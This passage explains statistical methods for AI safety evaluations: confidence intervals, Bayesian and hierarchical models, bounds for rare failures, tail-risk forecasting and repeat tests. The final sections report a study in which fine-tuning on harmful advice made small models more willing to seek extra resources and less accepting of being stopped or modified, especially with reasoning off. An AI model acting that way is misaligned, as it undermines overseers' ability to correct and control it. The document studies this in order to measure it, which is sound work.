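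For a simple difference between rates, the bootstrap adds little to Miller's clustered formula. When the clusters are the same size, the standard deviation of the resampled differences equals the clustered standard error, apart from simulation noise. The bootstrap is more useful for statistics that have no convenient formula. The developer in the example announced that harmful responses fell by a quarter. Recomputing the percentage change on each resampled set of scenarios would give an interval from roughly a 48% fall to a 9% rise.

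The choice of resampling scheme matters when each prompt has repeated responses. *Bootstrap confidence intervals for llm evaluation* (2026), from engineers at the job site Indeed, compares several schemes by simulation. Two gave intervals that were too wide, and one estimated a different quantity from the intended one. One scheme in the comparison reduces the repeated labels for each input to the most common label. On a safety test, this would change the target quantity, because a prompt that draws a harmful response on 40% of runs would usually count as harmless.

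The bootstrap resamples only the responses the test produced. If the judge flagged none of them, every resample also has no flags, and the interval runs from zero to zero. If the judge flagged one of 20 responses, the interval runs from 0 to 15%, while the Wilson interval extends to 24%. Bowyer and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals for the F1 score contain the true value too rarely. The F1 score measures a classifier's accuracy by combining the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of real cases it catches.

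Having few clusters causes similar trouble, however many prompts each one contains. Five scenarios allow only 126 different resamples. The resampled differences also vary too little, so the 95% interval would cover the true difference roughly 85% of the time even if the scenario averages followed a bell curve. A simple fix is to reduce each scenario to its average difference and replace 1.96 with the value from Student's t-distribution, 2.78 for five scenarios. But yes-or-no data violate the t-distribution's assumptions too. When Bowyer and colleagues tried t-intervals for comparing two models, coverage improved, but on the smallest tests the intervals were more than 100 points wide. Economists have worked on better bootstraps for clustered data, and Qiu cites a 2008 paper on them by Cameron, Gelbach and Miller.

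### The probability that the new model's rate is lower

A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the unknown rate before the test, and updates it with the data to get a *posterior*. For a count of flagged responses, the convenient choice of prior is a beta distribution. The flat prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After the judge flags k responses out of n, the posterior is:

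**Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)**

The posterior is Beta(61, 441) for the old model's rate and Beta(46, 456) for the new one's. If the two sets of results are independent, we can compare the rates by drawing many pairs of values, one from each distribution, and subtracting the old rate from the new. The new model's rate is lower in about 94% of the pairs. The middle 95% of the differences runs from −6.8 to +0.8 points. This range is a *credible interval*, which holds 95% of the probability given the statistical model, the prior and the data.

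The 94% is the probability that the rate fell at all. The same posterior gives an 85% probability that it fell by at least one point and only about a 50% probability that it fell by three or more.

A p-value, by contrast, is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two models' true rates were equal. Here the one-sided p-value, which counts only gaps in the new model's favour, is about 6%. The p-value and the posterior probability of improvement add up to 100% because the priors are flat and the samples are large, but the p-value is still not the probability that the models are equally safe. Calculating it requires no prior, but it does not measure how likely an improvement is.

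The 94% also depends on treating the two sets of responses as independent. If the analysis pairs responses by prompt, and the 45 prompts with differing labels split 30 to 15, the probability rises to about 99%. If the prompts include five related wordings of each scenario, accounting for that grouping lowers it back to roughly 94%. A Bayesian calculation that ignores how the data arose can be as misleading as any other.

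A flat prior is equivalent to adding two responses, one harmful and one harmless, so it has little influence on a single rate measured from 500 prompts. With only one flagged response in 20, however, it raises the estimate from 5% to 9%. A prior on the *change* in the rate can matter even in a large test. If earlier releases of the model typically raised or lowered the rate by about one point, the developer might use a bell-shaped prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of one point. Combining this prior with the unpaired result lowers the probability of an improvement from 94% to 76% and the expected fall from 3 points to 0.6.

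Statisticians disagree about which prior to use. Bowyer and colleagues use flat priors so that the results alone determine the error bars, and warn that reliable prior information is usually unavailable. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) in effect argue in *HiBayES* that a flat prior is often indefensible, since evaluators know roughly how hard a test is and how similar models did. They recommend using mildly informative priors, stating them openly, and checking what results they would predict before any data arrive. When comparing two releases, a developer can show the result under several priors, including a sceptical one. If the conclusion holds only under the most favourable prior, the test was too small to support it.

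The approach extends to judges that give grades instead of yes-or-no labels. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) replaces the beta distribution with its many-category version, the Dirichlet distribution, which still gives an average score and a credible interval by formula. The paper recommends declaring a difference only when two intervals do not overlap, but this rule is needlessly strict for credible intervals, as it is for confidence intervals.

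### Partial pooling

A developer with many small categories can use a *hierarchical* model, also called a multilevel model. It treats the categories' true rates as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution along with the rates. This approach, known as partial pooling, is a compromise between estimating each category separately, which gives noisy rates, and combining them all, which hides their differences.

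The clustered model that Bowyer and colleagues simulated shows the arithmetic. If the overall rate is θ, and a number d describes how alike the categories are, the estimate for a category with k flagged responses out of n is:

**(k + dθ) / (n + d)**

Suppose θ is 9% and d is 50. If the judge flagged 5 of 20 responses about hacking, the raw rate is 25% but the pooled estimate is 13.6%. If it flagged 25 of 100, the raw rate would be the same but the pooled estimate would be 19.7%, because pooling moves the estimate less toward the average when there is more data. A full analysis estimates θ and d from all the categories and includes the uncertainty about both in the intervals. When the categories differ by more than chance would explain, the estimate of d is small and pooling has little effect.

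The same idea applies at other levels. Pooling the wordings of a scenario accounts for the correlation between them, as clustered standard errors do in the simpler approach. Pooling related domains lets the results of a large coding test inform the estimate for a small test in another domain. Pooling across models uses the old model's results to help estimate the new one's rate. This is sensible if successive releases behave alike, but it also pulls the two models' estimates together, so a real change can look smaller than it is.

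If a model is unusually bad in one small category, partial pooling will make it look safer there by pulling that category's rate towards the average. If the 20 hacking prompts really did expose a new weakness, the pooled estimate of 13.6% would understate it. A developer should therefore publish the raw counts next to the pooled estimates.

### HiBayES and its three examples

Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, developed HiBayES, software that fits hierarchical models of the log-odds of success, log(p/(1−p)). They demonstrate it on three sets of results.

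In one HiBayES analysis, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The credible intervals for its accuracy were 44% to 49% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning. Averaging over all the answers would give about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. HiBayES put overall performance midway between the two domains. That is a better summary if both domains matter equally, but averaging the two domain scores gives nearly the same figure without a Bayesian model.

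Another example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. Ordinary t-tests found GPT-4o ahead on DS-1000, a coding test, and BoolQ, a reading test. HiBayES gave the same result, with DS-1000 intervals of 47% to 53% for GPT-4o and 34% to 40% for Claude. UK AISI's short account of the work, *HiBayES*, acknowledges that the differences are similar to those from conventional statistics.

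Luettgau and colleagues argue that conventional error bars are too narrow in both examples, but they compare one-standard-error bars, which cover the truth about 68% of the time, with 95% credible intervals. Ordinary 95% intervals are about as wide as theirs. For the coding score, the textbook formula gives 47% ± 2.8 points.

The remaining example uses a hierarchical model for a more complex comparison. Four AI models attempted GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents at three levels of difficulty, and two of them ran at several levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks, an AI model either always succeeded or always failed. The researchers therefore compared a binomial model with a beta-binomial one, which gives each task's success rate extra room to vary. The beta-binomial model scored better on expected accuracy in predicting new data. Its estimates showed that more reasoning effort helped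 o3-mini at every difficulty level, but helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks. A t-test on averaged scores could not have separated these effects.

The paper also claims reliable estimates from fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, but its examples do not establish this. The GAIA data have only ten attempts per task and model, but 11,650 attempts in all, and the intervals cannot be checked because nobody knows the true success rates. The priors are another reason to doubt the claim. In the example with two domains, the prior puts each domain's log-odds within around 0.1 of their common average, or about 2.5 percentage points near a rate of 50%. The actual scores were 37 points apart. Thousands of answers easily outweigh such a prior, but by a rough calculation 20 answers per domain would not, and the estimated scores for the two domains would be nearly the same.

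Luettgau and colleagues count two models as equivalent if the narrower credible interval lies wholly inside the wider one. Evaluators should not adopt this rule, because an interval can contain another just by being wide. For example, the rule would treat 1 flagged response in 20 (credible interval 1.2% to 23.8%) as equivalent to 60 in 500 (9.4% to 15.1%). Evaluators should instead compare the posterior for the difference between the models with a margin chosen in advance.

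### NIST's mixed models

Keller and colleagues recommend a related method, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, the log-odds that a language model answers a question correctly equals the model's ability plus the question's easiness. "Mixed" means the analysis estimates each model's ability directly but treats the questions' easiness as random draws from a bell curve. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, has the same structure.

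NIST used GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, to compare methods for estimating benchmark accuracy (on a fixed set of questions) and generalized accuracy (over similar questions). For benchmark accuracy, the ordinary interval was much too wide. For generalized accuracy, it was valid but still the widest. Averaging several attempts at each question narrowed the interval, and the mixed model narrowed it further, while the estimated scores stayed similar.

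This precision depends on extra assumptions, including one about the shape of the difficulty distribution. NIST says the model must also be well specified, and notes that evaluators can check some of its assumptions against the results.

A mixed model also shows how much of the variation comes from differences between questions and how much from repeated attempts at the same question. On two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, the tested models averaged about 83%. In "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables of data, they were fairly consistent on any one question but varied more between questions. In "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid, they were less consistent on the same question. An evaluator with money for more runs should spend it on new questions for "Penguins in a Table", whereas repeated attempts would help more for "Formal Fallacies".

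The estimated difficulty of each question can expose faults in a test. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 language models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. On a safety test, the same analysis could identify prompts that every model fails, perhaps because the prompt is harmless and the judge's instructions are wrong.

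### Choosing a method

A single rate measured on unrelated prompts rarely needs more than Wilson's interval. It did as well as the Bayesian interval in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, it needs no prior, and readers can check it from two published counts. For comparing two models on several hundred prompts from dozens of scenarios, the clustered paired formula or a bootstrap over scenarios is usually enough. UK AISI's large-sample examples support this, since the elaborate statistical model and the t-test led to the same conclusions.

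The case for Bayesian methods is strongest when there are few clusters, or when prompts are grouped into categories and each model was run under several settings. Bowyer and colleagues' simulations are the best evidence for small clustered tests because the true rates were known, though the favourable priors weaken that evidence. NIST's results show that modelling the questions can also help in larger tests. The drawback is that readers have more choices to examine. HiBayES estimates the posterior by random simulation, so its users also need to check that separate runs agree before they trust the output.

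*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) shows how to make one of these choices openly. In this trial, some novices had a language model's help with five biology tasks and others had only the internet. The researchers fitted models that treated the tasks as unrelated and models that partially pooled them, then chose a pooled model because it better predicted results left out of the fitting.

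Better intervals do not determine how much weight each kind of request should get. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that neither Miller's formulas nor HiBayES models how people will use the system. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's coding and reasoning scores averaged about two thirds, but its success rate would be about 51% if 90% of users' requests were about coding and resembled the test questions.

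## Rare failures: what zero or a few observed cases can show

Some of the failures that matter most, such as giving working instructions for a biological weapon, are so rare that a test may not produce any. Suppose the developer sends 500 requests for such instructions to the new model and the judge flags nothing. The measured rate is zero, but a model that gives harmful help once in a thousand requests would pass this test 61% of the time.

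### No failures in 500 responses

A clean result rules out only those failure rates that would have made it very unlikely. If the true rate is p and the responses are independent, the chance of no failures in n responses is (1−p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.00. For 500 responses the bound is 0.6%, or about one in 167. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had more than 30 cases and had yet to see a particular complication.

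The rule gives a one-sided bound. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval leaves 2.5% in the upper tail, which raises the 3 to 3.7 and the bound to 0.74%, so a report should state which it uses. Either bound applies to the rate of *flagged* responses, and the rate of harmful responses could be higher if the judge misses some harm.

A Bayesian analysis with a flat prior also gives an upper bound of 0.6%. Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice for someone who claims no prior knowledge, gives 0.38%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cites such conflicts as a reason to use a prior that reflects what is known. It also warns against using a cautious upper bound in later calculations. Multiplying the 0.6% bound by a million requests gives 6,000 harmful answers, three times the expected number from the flat-prior analysis.

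### From two failures to none

Now suppose the judge had flagged two of the old model's 500 responses and none of the new model's. This would be very weak evidence of improvement, even though the developer could truthfully write that observed failures fell by 100%. If the models were equally safe, both failures would come from the old model a quarter of the time, so the two-sided p-value is 0.5. With no failures from the new model, the old model would have needed at least six for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

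The rule of three does not help with this comparison. A reader who compared the old model's observed 0.4% with the new model's upper bound of 0.6% might even conclude that safety had worsened. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that applying the rule to one treatment and a different method to the other can produce this kind of incoherence.

Small tests miss deteriorations just as easily. Suppose an update raises the true failure rate from 0.4% to 0.9%. By the power formula for two separate samples, detecting this 80% of the time takes:

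**n = 2.80² × (0.004 × 0.996 + 0.009 × 0.991) / 0.005² ≈ 4,050**

Detecting the rise reliably takes 4,050 independent responses from each model, which would produce about 16 failures from the old model and 36 from the new one. With 500 responses each, an exact test would detect the rise only about 7% of the time. Pairing the responses by prompt would reduce the number needed only if the models tend to fail on the same prompts.

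### How much a clean result should change one's mind

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the strength of a clean result with a likelihood ratio. Take two hypotheses about one model: its harm rate is either p or some fraction r of p. The ratio compares the chance of a clean result under the two:

**Λ₀ = [ (1 − p) / (1 − rp) ]ⁿ**

If no failures are observed, the new odds of the higher rate are its prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio Λ₀. With 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench test, and candidate failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ₀ is 0.77. Someone who began with even odds would still give the higher rate a probability of 44%.

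To push the ratio down to a chosen threshold τ, the evaluator needs:

**n ≥ ln τ / ln[ (1 − p) / (1 − rp) ] ≈ −ln τ / [ p(1 − r) ]**

The threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, so τ is 0.01. The table gives the number of prompts needed for several purposes when the lower rate is half the higher one. All the figures are Kaur's except the last two in the bottom row, which follow from the power formula.

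| Purpose of the test | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean result halves the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Model with rate p passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Clean result divides the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Clean result divides the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
| Test finds a halving between two models 80% of the time (prompts per model) | 4,670 | about 47,000 | about 471,000 |

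Judging whether one model's failure rate is acceptably low therefore takes far fewer prompts than showing that it is half another model's. Both tasks become impractical for very rare harms. If 100,000 prompts is the most anyone can run, finding no failures cannot even halve the odds for rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur claims only that, on current evidence, a particular weapons risk could be that rare.

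Kaur also asks when a clean result is stronger evidence than one observed failure. A single failure in n responses multiplies the odds of the higher rate by (1/r) × [(1−p)/(1−rp)]ⁿ⁻¹, which is 1.54 in the example with 520 prompts. The two results are equally strong evidence, in opposite directions, when the harm rate is about ln(1/r) / [2n(1−r)]. For a halving on 520 prompts, that rate is 0.13%, and the clean result is stronger evidence at higher rates.

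That finding is less striking than it sounds, because at rates above about 0.27% a single failure also favours the *lower* rate, since the higher rate would have produced more failures. In Kaur's comparison at a 1% rate, a clean result carries 1.4 times the evidence of one failure, but both results favour safety. A failure counts against the model and is still outweighed by a clean result only at rates between 0.13% and 0.27%. A failure that evaluators can reproduce also proves that the model is capable of the harm, which no number of clean responses can disprove.

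### Eight test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight published test suites, simulating a comparison between a model with a 1% harm rate and one with 0.5%. A one-sided test had a 14.9% chance of detecting the difference on XSTest (250 prompts), 18.7% on HarmBench (400), 22.6% on AdvBench and 59.3% on a 2,100-question subset of SafetyBench. None of the eight suites reached 80%. If the harm rate started at 8% instead, four of the suites would be large enough to detect a halving.

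The suites are more useful for showing that one model's failure rate is below 1%, since seven of the eight have at least the 299 prompts this requires. But a model with a failure rate of 0.1% would have no failures on AdvBench 59% of the time, and none on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT 73% of the time.

Only the suites' sizes differ in this calculation, so the percentages are not a ranking of the suites. Kaur assumed the harm rates, and not all of the suites measure harm. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe questions that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice exam. The simulation also ignores any gain from pairing.

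### Dependent trials and fixed hypotheses

The calculations so far assume that responses are independent. The earlier version of the example had 100 scenarios, each in five wordings. With no failures in the 500 responses, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.6% if wordings of the same scenario fail independently, but 3% if they always fail together. If their correlation is 0.3, the beta-binomial model that Kaur recommends for clustered prompts gives a bound of about 1%.

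Failures often depend on a few features of the prompt. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated roughly 100,000 versions of each of several school maths problems by changing names and numbers. On one problem, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b-low, a small OpenAI model run at low reasoning effort, involved the fraction 2/7. The rule of three would still hold if the test prompts were drawn at random from the requests of interest, because each draw would have the same chance of hitting the weak spot. But safety prompts are seldom drawn at random, and a test with no failures gives no bound on failures at a weak spot that none of its prompts touch.

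Sampling several responses per prompt raises a similar problem. Kaur describes a test in the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, where four of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The exact 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt and did not publish how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users would experience.

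Comparing two exact rates is also a simplification, because a model's failure rate could be any value and the result depends on which two the evaluator chooses. For 520 prompts, the baseline rate at which zero failures are as strong evidence for a reduction as one failure is against it rises from 0.10% to 0.25% as the assumed reduction grows from 10% to 90%. An evaluator with no reason to single out two rates can report the upper bound or a posterior over all rates.

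Kaur, who works at the security company APIsec, wrote this preprint alone. The formulas are elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and anyone can check them, but the harm rates assumed in the audit deserve more caution.

Kaur extends the likelihood ratio to experts who adapt their attacks as they go. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts would at a rate of 0.1%. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, five failed campaigns together provide less evidence than one does in the first case. These success rates are invented, and measuring real ones requires reference models already known to be safe or unsafe. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the expert tried.

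### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

Counting failures soon becomes impractical as they get rarer. Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes ten million responses. Evaluators can learn more from each prompt by estimating how likely it is to produce a failure, even if it has not produced one yet.

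A model's probability of answering a given question harmfully is often low but not zero. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five small open models the 313 StrongREJECT questions. At temperature zero, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each question, 74% of the questions got at least one harmful answer.

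Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to forecast the riskiest prompt in a deployment much larger than the test. The method comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs such as floods:

1. Estimate each test prompt's *elicitation probability* p, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
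3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n to forecast the highest score among n prompts, and convert that score back to a probability.

Suppose the fitted line gives one prompt in 100 an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001%, and one in 1,000 a probability of at least 0.01%. The method then forecasts that one prompt in 10,000 will reach about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 about 1.7%. The forecast depends on the line staying straight far beyond the data.

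Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests per substance, fitted the line on 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared its forecasts with the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these tests, the "behaviour" was the model producing one exact sentence, whose probability takes little computation to calculate.

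The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the worst 28% missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. In a smaller check that looked for a telltale keyword anywhere in sampled responses, the straight line's average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude.

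Errors of this size matter when someone uses forecasts to compare two models. The paper's closest test of this compared two models as writers of attacks, to see which would find the riskier prompt with the same amount of compute. The forecasts picked the right model in 63% of 223 settings, while always naming the more frequent winner would have been right in 54%. When the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. A forecast that a new model's worst case is a third as likely as the old one's would therefore be weak evidence.

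The largest extrapolation was from 100 test prompts to 90,000 held-out prompts, far fewer than the billions of requests a popular model receives. The test and deployment prompts also came from the same generator, whereas real attackers adapt.

### Work since the original forecasts

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) separate the forecast error into three parts. The first is noise from having few high scores, which tends to make the forecast too high when there are ten scores. The second comes from curvature in the tail and can make the forecast too high or too low. The third comes from a test that contains none of the rare prompts that are most dangerous, which makes the forecast too low. Fitting the line differently cannot remove this third error, because the scores of ordinary prompts may carry no information about the missing ones.

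On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. The behaviour measured was starting a response with an offensive word, which is a mild stand-in for serious harm. Still, Jones and colleagues saw forecasts that tended to be too high, and this result is a reason not to rely on that tendency. Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning models so that the forecast becomes accurate, which cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their main experiments. They trained language models of at most 8 billion parameters, and they caution that such training could lower the risk scores without making a model safer.

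Angell and colleagues improve the input to the forecast by estimating the probability that the model gives any response a judge would call harmful, rather than the probability of one exact sentence. They sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then weight each response by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it than the unsafe version was. With 500 samples, this method can measure probabilities near one in 10,000, but it requires access to the model's weights.

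The estimated chance of a harmful answer could depend heavily on wording. For Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, it was roughly one in a million for a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for a paraphrase of that question. The researchers also forecast the worst case on unseen prompts, and the forecasts agreed well with the results. This was an easier test than Jones and colleagues' because the unseen set was only about 2.3 times as large as the test set, and a random split would have left paraphrases of nearly every question in both sets.

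Kim and colleagues sample more heavily from prompts on which the model has already failed, then reweight the results to estimate the overall failure rate. This method needed up to 156 times fewer responses than random sampling for the same precision. On one maths problem, it distinguished two models that both scored above 99.9%, with failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%. But it needs some failures to start from, and the researchers excluded pairs of models and problems that produced too few failures.

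*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) avoids that requirement by using a graded measure of severity, such as the length of a runaway response. The method finds the worst responses in a first batch, searches nearby for worse ones, and multiplies the probabilities of the successive steps. It can work with as few as 200 responses and without access to the weights. The prompts are token strings drawn from an artificial distribution, so two models can be compared on equal terms, but the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often real users would see the behaviour.

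## Repeat tests: how far scores move when the model has not changed

A confidence interval covers only the sources of error included in its formula. A more direct check is to measure the same model twice and see how far its score moves. This is called a repeat test, or a null test because the true change is zero. If an unchanged model's score often moves by three points, a three-point drop between two models is not worth reporting.

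In the example, the developer would send the 500 prompts to the old model again, with the same settings and the same judge. Suppose the judge flags 60 responses in the first run and 56 in the second. This gap of 0.8 points is a poor guide to the usual spread, because two noisy runs sometimes land close together by luck. The labels on individual prompts tell the developer much more. Suppose 36 prompts change label between the runs, 20 from harmful to harmless and 16 the other way. Each is equally likely to change in either direction, so the standard deviation of the difference between runs is:

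**SD(repeat) = √(number of changed labels) / n = √36 / 500 = 1.2 points**

About one repeat in 20 would differ from the first run by more than 2.4 points. The new model scored three points lower than the old one, so randomness in the responses is unlikely to explain the drop.

Changes smaller than 2.4 points are not worth reporting, but a larger change can still be due to error. Both runs use the same prompts, so the repeat test does not measure how much the score depends on which prompts the developer chose.

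A repeat test should also vary whatever else differed between the two measurements. If the developer tested the old model in March on one server and the new model in June on another, two runs on the same afternoon would miss any effect of the server. Measuring that effect takes several sessions, because each session provides only one value. With five sessions, the true standard deviation of the shifts between sessions could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed one, even if the shifts follow a bell curve.

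Repeat tests are needed even when the temperature is set to zero. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, ran one model at temperature zero on two machines, and the responses diverged after a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words). The machines added numbers in different orders, which changed the rounding. Messing cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which differences in computing infrastructure changed results by up to nine percentage points at temperature zero.

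### Known changes and equivalence bounds

A judge that labelled every response harmless would pass every repeat test, because the score would be zero every time. Evaluators therefore also need to change the model in a known way and check that the score moves. When a score does not move, they need an equivalence bound, which is the largest change the test could have missed.

Kaplan combined all three in a study of methods that make language models cheaper to run, such as storing their weights with fewer bits. An AI judge rated responses to 220 prompts from 1 to 7. Two samples from the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, differed by 0.05 points on average (95% interval −0.18 to +0.08). Individual results were much less stable. The two samples were both right or both wrong on only 31 of 40 hard maths and programming tasks with checkable answers.

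Another of Kaplan's null tests checked the software. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the text and the full model accepts or replaces each token, under a rule that provably leaves the full model's output probabilities unchanged, apart from rounding. A difference in ratings would suggest a bug, and this test exposed two during development. In the final runs, the difference was +0.05 on Qwen and −0.14 on a Llama model from Meta. The interval for Llama, −0.27 to −0.01, narrowly excludes zero. Even when the software is correct, one such interval in 20 excludes zero by chance, so this result is a reason to investigate but does not prove there is a bug.

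As the known change, Kaplan used two versions of Qwen that skip some of the model's layers. Earlier measurements had put their losses at 0.59 and 1.05 rating points. The new test detected both losses in the right order but measured them at about twice the predicted size. Kaplan attributes the difference to random sampling of responses, which the earlier measurements did not use, and to the addition of harder problems. The test showed that the judge can detect losses of this kind, but it could not confirm their size.

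Kaplan compared each altered version with the average of two runs of the original. With a single reference run, a lucky or unlucky result shifts every comparison in the same direction. In a pilot with one reference run, about half the variance in a version's score was shared with the other versions. With two runs, the shared variance fell to 12%.

Before collecting the data, Kaplan set the margin for equivalence at 0.3 rating points. The version with 4-bit weights passed, but the 3-bit version failed, losing 0.5 points on English prose and 1.1 on multi-step maths.

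An evaluator who has not set a margin can report the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval. In the clustered version of the example, the interval runs from −6.3 to +0.3 points, so the equivalence bound is 6.3 points. A developer who reports "no significant change" on these data should add that the rate could have moved by as much as 6.3 points.

### Drift from known amounts of harmful training

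Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new data, can change the model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applied the same approach to this problem. It used two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no separate reasoning phase. Kaplan fine-tuned both on answers to 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all.

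The main comparisons were with the same model fine-tuned on correct answers only. Even fine-tuning on correct medical advice lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points from the unmodified model's rate. In a comparison with the unmodified model, part of the effect of fine-tuning itself would have looked like an effect of the harmful answers.

Kaplan tested the models on three sets of questions. One set, which Kaplan calls self-interest, asked whether the model would decline resources or powers beyond what its task needed. Another asked whether it would accept being stopped or modified. These two sets each had 30 questions in six wordings. The third had 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, in one wording each. Another language model judged whether each answer was "aligned", and hedged answers counted as not aligned.

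Each model answered every question twice in every configuration, which gave 40 repeat tests for each question set. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 self-interest tests, as expected by chance, in one oversight test, and in no harmful-request tests. These results support the width of the intervals, but they are not evidence that the judge is accurate, because two samples from the same model have the same expected score under any judge.

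The smallest change that a comparison would detect 80% of the time ranged from 2.5 to 23.3 points. Three of the comparisons show why it varied so much:

| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: 75% harmful advice vs none | 3.2 points | 5.7 points | 14.7 points |
| Qwen, reasoning off: 25% harmful advice vs none | 8.0 points | 8.7 points | 21.7 points |
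| Llama: correct advice vs unmodified | 10.8 points | 11.3 points | 19.6 points |

With reasoning on, Qwen gave the aligned answer to about 95% of the self-interest questions, so there was little variation to obscure a change. Llama gave it about 63% of the time. The harmful requests, which most resemble an ordinary safety test, gave the least precise results because there were only 35 of them. Kaplan would have needed 50 to 140 self-interest questions, instead of 30, to detect a five-point change in the noisier configurations.

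In the study's six safety-test comparisons, correlation between answers to related wordings of the same question multiplied the variance by a factor that rose steadily with the size of the drift, from 0.9 for a change of about one point to 3.0 for a change of 43 points. The example's three-point improvement stops being significant once this factor exceeds about 1.3. The correlation of 0.3 assumed earlier gives a factor of 2.2, which may be too high for such a small change, although Kaplan has only one comparison in that range.

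An overall score can change little while one behaviour changes a lot. In a preliminary run covering seven traits, fully harmful training lowered Qwen's overall score by 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4, but self-interest alone worsened by about 18 points. Kaplan chose the two traits with the clearest shifts for the main study and wrote new questions for them, because when a trait is picked for its large change, some of that change is likely due to luck. On the new questions, self-interest worsened by 12 points.

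### The same model with reasoning on and off

Kaplan then tested the fine-tuned versions of Qwen with reasoning switched off. The table gives the change in the share of aligned answers on self-interest, compared with training on correct advice only.

| Harmful share of the training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 points | −15.0 points |
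| 75% | −1.2 points | −30.4 points |
| 90% | −8.7 points | −36.1 points |
| 100% | −12.1 points | −42.9 points |

With 75% harmful advice and reasoning on, the 95% interval runs from −3.2 to +1.4 points, and the equivalence bound is 2.9 points. An evaluator who ran only this test could have reported a precise finding of almost no change. With reasoning off, the same model's rate of aligned answers was 30 points lower. It also gave harmful answers to 42% of medical questions outside its training data, compared with 2% with reasoning on. An equivalence bound applies only to the configuration tested, and companies often shorten or switch off reasoning in the models they deploy to save money.

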